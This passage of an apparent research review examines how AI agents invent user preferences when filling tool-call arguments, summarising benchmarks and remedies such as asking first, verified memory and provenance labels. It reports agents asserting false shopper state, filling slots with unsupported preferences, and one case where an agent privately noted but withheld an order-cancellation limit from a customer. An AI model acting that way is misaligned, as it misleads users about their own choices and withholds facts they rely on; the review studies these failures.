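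Ning and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria, but it was given the user's profile and a list of the required values. Sun and colleagues' judge had to decide what three remarks supported, and it also agreed closely with a human annotator. In the same study, the models' checks on their own claims were a poor basis for comparing models. A developer should therefore use a separate judge and test it on the agent's own calls, including some where the right answer is to leave the slot empty.

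### Checking claims against real shopping logs

Some claims about a user can be checked without a judge, because the software has already recorded the answer. *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 90 real shopping sessions from a fashion retailer and a seller of luxury goods. All four authors work for Rezolve AI, which sells shopping assistants and so has an interest in showing that assistants make false claims about users and that its method prevents them.

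The team replayed each session event by event and calculated what was in the cart and whether the shopper had started checkout or completed an order. At each point, the team asked four models about the shopper's progress and compared their answers with the log. The main results cover whether the cart was empty and whether checkout had begun. The sessions came from real shoppers, but no assistant gave them the models' answers.

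Without access to the calculated state, the four models wrongly asserted that something had happened in 2.4% to 8.5% of their answers. GPT-4o, an old model, had the highest rate. These rates don't count "unknown" as an answer. GPT-4o said "unknown" to 38% of the questions, so it made unsupported assertions on about 5% of all questions. The denominator matters even more for Kimi K2. When the team encouraged it to say "unknown" if unsure, its rate per answer rose from 4.1% to 8.1%, but it answered so few questions that its rate per question fell from about 4.1% to 2.2%.

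All four models were at least 99.5% accurate when the prompt included the calculated state. They only had to repeat that state, so this shows that the log is a better source than the model's memory of the session, but not that the models had become better at judging evidence.

The team then showed 42 people five shopping scenarios with either verified or unverified replies, 21 people in each group. Rezolve recruited the participants from its own organisation and personal networks. Those who saw verified replies rated their trust at 4.3 out of 7 on average, against 3.5 for the others, and judged 66% of the replies factually correct, against 43%. But in one scenario, 71% judged the unverified reply correct and only 29% the verified one, even though the unverified reply wrongly said that checkout had started. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that people missed the error because the rest of the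 reply was accurate. If people can miss a false statement about their own checkout, receiving few complaints is weak evidence that an agent isn't inventing preferences.

The study doesn't measure invented preferences. A log can show whether a cart is empty, but no logged event establishes that a user dislikes hotels rated 4.3. Part of the method would still work for preferences. For example, a program could flag the claim "you always filter by rating" if the log shows that the user never set a rating filter. Carvalho and colleagues list preference history among the things they hope to add.

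Dash and colleagues provide independent evidence from a product in use. They studied ChatGPT memories and found that 9% had weak support or none. Their study covers saved notes, not tool calls. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for ByteDance, tested models offline on 5,648 real shopping sessions. When the shopper's first search was vague, GPT-5.2 picked the product the shopper later bought 23.8% of the time without any history and 25.6% of the time with up to 60 past records. Shoppers' own histories worked better than shuffled ones, so the history had some influence, but most of the model's choices must have been based on something else. The benchmark doesn't record whether that was the wording of the search, the product descriptions or an invented preference.

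A company with a live booking agent could measure the harm directly. For a random share of searches, it could drop the filters that an audit had labelled unsupported, then count how often users chose a hotel that those filters would have hidden.

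## Remedies that have been tested

A remedy can make an agent more accurate without making it invent less. In the earlier example of an audit with 600 open slots, suppose a better memory raises the number of supported slots filled correctly from 180 to 220. The agent looks much more capable, but it may still fill 90 other slots with unsupported preferences. Most published remedies have only accuracy figures. The main exception is a step that makes the agent ask its questions before it starts work, because iPrefBench takes the details known only to the user and counts how many the agent asked about.

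### Asking before acting

Before the agent started operating the phone, Ning and colleagues gave it the task and Jordan's full log, and told it to list the choices that the request left open and that depended on Jordan's preferences or intentions. It had to settle what it could from the log, then write one short question for each important detail that remained. If nothing remained, it could return an empty list.

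| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details correct | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Recall of ask-only details | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision of questions | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Questions sent per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

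If there are 113 ask-only details, as the percentages imply, Sonnet 5 failed to ask about 84 of them without the extra step and 17 with it. Any value it entered for a detail it hadn't asked about was a guess or a preset, so this is good evidence that the step reduces unsupported values. The gain in task success is less certain. With 130 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points if the two sets of runs are independent, so Qwen's improvement could be due to chance.

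The drawback is a large number of needless questions. By the same calculation, Sonnet 5 went from about 48 requests for information to 226, and 67 of the 178 extra requests covered a new ask-only detail. Qwen made 94 extra requests, of which 54 were useful. At half a minute per request, as in the hotel example, Sonnet 5's extra requests would take Jordan about 89 minutes and produce 19 more correct tasks, a little under five minutes for each additional correct task. Most people would spend that long to avoid a flight on the wrong day, but perhaps not to avoid the wrong iced coffee.

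The instructions had already told the agent not to pad its list, so telling it to ask only necessary questions is evidently not enough. But some of the "unnecessary" requests may have been reasonable. The scoring treats a request as unnecessary if it isn't on the reviewers' list of details that the agent could learn only by asking. An agent that asked whether a user had a minimum hotel rating would therefore lose precision unless a reviewer had listed ratings.

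### Choosing which questions to ask

If an agent can ask only a few questions, it should pick those whose answers reveal the most about the user's preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* presents CAPE, a method for choosing them. The method covers how an assistant should explain something, such as a medical answer, not what it should book. Each task has 15 possible preferences, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about two to four of them.

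CAPE first studies complete preference profiles from many simulated users to learn which preferences tend to occur together. It then follows these steps with each new user:

1. Start from how common each kind of user is in the population.
2. For every question not yet asked, calculate how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the user on average, and ask the best one.
3. Update the estimate of what kind of user this is.
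4. Repeat until the limit of five questions.
5. Predict the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and give it to a language model that writes the answer.

Let z be the kind of user and v an answer. The update in step 3 is Bayes' rule:

P(z | v) = P(v | z) P(z) / P(v)

The expected reduction in step 2 is

gain = H(z) − Σ P(v) H(z | v)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers.

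A hotel example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 60% of users are thrifty and 40% want comfort, and that 10% of thrifty users and 80% of comfort-seekers would pay extra for a quiet room. The uncertainty about which group a user belongs to starts at 0.97 bits, and asking about quiet rooms removes 0.39 of them on average. A question that both groups answer the same way removes none. If the user says yes, the chance that they want comfort rises from 40% to 0.32/0.38, or 84%. Now suppose 70% of comfort-seekers and 20% of thrifty users insist on four stars. The same answer raises the chance that this user insists on four stars from 40% to 62%, even though the agent didn't ask about stars.

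The main results come from a version that uses linear regression instead of fixed user types. In some subjects, this version asks about the preference it is least sure of instead of calculating the gain. An answer written with the user's true profile scores 100 on the scale described earlier.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
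| CollabLLM, trained for general conversation | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE's advantage comes mostly from using correlations between preferences. Without them, its scores stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. When it used them, five random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average and a complete profile. Five well-chosen questions closed 24%, so choosing carefully saved about one question. When two users gave different answers, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions.

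None of this measures fabrication, and step 5 could encourage it. The 62% in the hotel example is a fair estimate, but an agent that turned it into a four-star filter would be inventing a preference. CAPE does provide the explicit probability needed for the rule for asking or acting. The paper recommends telling users when a response rests on inferred preferences and letting them correct those preferences, but tests neither measure. A developer would also need a fixed list of preferences and complete profiles from many people, and real people may answer less consistently than the simulated users did.

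### Checking a preference against the record

PREFINE, the memory method that Yoon and colleagues developed alongside MPT, keeps a short written hypothesis about what the user prefers. It revises the hypothesis after every session in a loop:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the current hypothesis, the new session and the tool calls made in it, and proposes a new hypothesis.
2. **Verify.** The model compares the proposal with the whole record so far. It checks that the evidence supports the proposal, that the proposal is general enough to apply to other tools and specific enough to act on, and that it is consistent with how the user's behaviour has changed over time.
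3. **Refine.** If the proposal fails, the model rewrites it using the verifier's feedback, up to five times. A proposal that passes replaces the old hypothesis.

For the thrifty traveller described earlier, the model might first propose "likes cheap restaurants". After the traveller chooses a free attraction and a compact car, the verifier could reject this as too narrow, and the model might then write "prefers low-cost options", which also applies to flights.

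GPT-5 scored 66.2 on context-free requests with PREFINE, up from 40.7 when given the full history. On Transfer, where the agent has to infer a value that never appears in the history, its score nearly doubled, but only to 39.9.

To find out which part of the loop mattered, the team removed parts of it and averaged the context-free scores of three smaller models.

| What the models received | Score |
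|---|---|
| Full history | 29.7 |
| Hypothesis, no checking or rewriting | 21.5 |
| Hypothesis rewritten up to five times, no checking | 13.4 |
| Hypothesis checked and rewritten up to five times | 57.9 |

Rewriting the notes helped only when the model checked them against the record. Repeated rewriting without this check made the notes worse. A single round with verification scored 55.7, and allowing ten rounds brought no further gain.

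PREFINE's verifier checks whether a preference is supported or invented, so the method should reduce fabrication. It is still unclear whether it does, because the main results don't separate out the cases where an argument should stay empty. Yoon and colleagues also compared the final hypotheses with the users' annotated preferences by hand. In 380 of 459 histories, the hypothesis captured at least one annotated preference, but that count doesn't measure how often it also included a preference the user had never shown.

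Building the hypothesis takes about 8,900 tokens per session, slightly fewer than Mem0 and about a third as many as A-MEM. The finished hypothesis adds only 26 tokens to each request and is short enough for a user to read and correct. Yoon and colleagues recommend showing it to users, but they did not test this with people.

### Training on preferences that always exist

In APOLLO, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to follow preferences. They trained it on 15 of the benchmark's 20 users and kept the other five for testing. The model made eight attempts at each training item. An attempt scored one point if its whole sequence of tool calls matched the reference, and zero otherwise. Training made the higher-scoring attempts in each group of eight more likely.

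On the five unseen users, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 74.2% with 4,000-token contexts. The model had trained only at that length, but it scored 70.7% at 12,000 tokens. The gain is large for a small model, and training took only 50 steps on eight graphics processors. However, the test used the same 15 tools as training, so the model could have learned which of their arguments tend to depend on a preference. That knowledge might not help it with an unfamiliar booking site.

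Every training item contained a user preference, so the model was never rewarded for leaving an argument empty when the user had none. Its instructions also told it not to ask questions. It may have learned to look harder for evidence of preferences, to fill every argument regardless of evidence, or both. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because all its items contain a preference too, and Chen and colleagues analysed errors only in models they had not trained.

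A different mix of training items would change the incentive. Let e be the chance that the history holds a relevant preference, and g the chance that the agent finds the right value if it does. Suppose that the agent earns one point for the right value, or for leaving the slot empty when there is no preference. Filling the slot then earns eg on average and leaving it empty earns 1 − e, so filling pays only if

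e > 1 / (1 + g)

With g at 0.7, the agent should be at least 59% sure that a preference exists before it fills the slot. In APOLLO, e is always 1, so filling the slot is always the better choice. A developer could add training histories that lack the relevant session and reward the model for leaving the argument out or asking the user. Testing the trained model on such histories would also show whether the original training made it invent more preferences.

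### Reminders, second attempts and memory systems

Some remedies change only the model's input. Chen and colleagues tested four of them on APOLLO. With Qwen3-8B, a reminder to consider the preferences in the history raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points, and retrieving the three sessions most relevant to the request raised it by 4.5 points. A memory summarising the preferences in each session raised it by 7.4 points at 2,000 tokens and 13.3 points at 8,000.

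The fourth method, Reflexion, gave the model a second attempt after a failure and raised accuracy by 7.6 points. But the prompt included the fact that the first solution had failed, and a deployed agent seldom gets this information. Guessing again after a known failure can also raise the score.

In MPT, by contrast, several memory systems made the results worse. The table gives average F1 scores for five models on context-free requests.

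| What the models received | Recall | Induction | Transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 35.3 |
| Retrieved utterances | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 | 34.7 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 | 60.6 |

The benchmarks probably disagree because they hide the preference differently. In APOLLO, one session reveals it, usually while the user is doing the same kind of task, so a search for similar sessions has a good chance of finding it. In MPT, the evidence may be spread over sessions about a restaurant, a museum and a rental car, and a search based on "Book a flight for my trip" is unlikely to return any of them. When the request came with conversation that supplied other details, all five systems did better on average than supplying the full history,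 so a developer who tests only detailed requests could miss the problem.

A reminder to use the user's preferences could prompt an agent to invent a preference when the history contains none, and neither set of results can rule this out.

### Provenance labels

Sun and colleagues propose labelling everything an assistant stores about a user as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The assistant would treat inferences without a link as hypotheses. They did not test this proposal, but *HabitusMem* tests something similar. A trained model reads the history and the current request, then writes notes with separate fields for the claim, its evidence, the situations it applies to, and its status (active, replaced or withdrawn). For example, a note about an oat-milk order can be limited to one delivery, and a withdrawn taste for spicy food stays on record but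 is marked so that the agent does not use it.

To measure the effect of the labels, the team trained a second model on the same notes without them. On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers, the labels raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with another. On VitaBench 2.0, the labels raised the second agent's average score by 1.8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. The first agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task more often with unlabelled notes (17.3%) than with labelled ones (13.1%).

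The labels may have been too unreliable to help much. When the team prepared the training notes, its software checked their format but not whether their contents were true, so a model could learn to write a convincing evidence field for a claim without evidence. Even accurate labels may have little effect if the agent can ignore them, as agents often did in the study by Zhan and colleagues. A stricter design would have ordinary software read the label and prevent assumed values from becoming filters. *HabitusMem* measures accuracy but doesn't count invented preferences, so the effect of labels on fabrication remains unknown.

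### Assumptions the user can see and change

Disclosure depends on users noticing what the agent tells them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find mistakes by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, 12 people used its normal display, which lists each step. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the shopping cart held three items and believed it, though the cart held only two.

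The team then designed an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small and the errors were not invented preferences, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on disclosure.

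An agent may also record an assumption without telling the user. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shop's agent that could cancel only a whole order, not a single item. Without a tool for private reasoning, the agent told the customer this, and the customer decided not to cancel. When it had to use the tool, it noted the relevant context privately but left the limit out of its reply, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows why developers should check the messages users receive as well as the agent's notes.

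Similar proposals exist outside shopping and booking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) finds that research agents usually answer vague questions without signalling that information is missing, and calls for agents that make their assumptions visible. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) does this for programming. A model writes the code along with a list the developer can revise, showing the choices that the request left open, such as how to handle errors. Because the list covers decisions the model has already made, nobody has to know in advance what to ask, which could help with silent defaults. For a hotel search, ordinary software could build the list from the tool call by showing every argument the user didn't state.

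### Sorting instead of filtering

The earlier calculations favour sorting hotels by a guessed preference over filtering them. But iPrefBench, APOLLO and MPT don't compare the two, so the case for sorting rests on reasoning about what users can still see. Sorting also wouldn't stop the agent from inventing preferences, since it would still be guessing that the user cares about ratings.

Some users need a filter, like the woman in VitaBench 2.0 who requires a minimum shop rating. The software would have to allow a filter when the user has stated the limit or the history supports it, and sort otherwise, so it would still depend on a reliable record of where each value came from.
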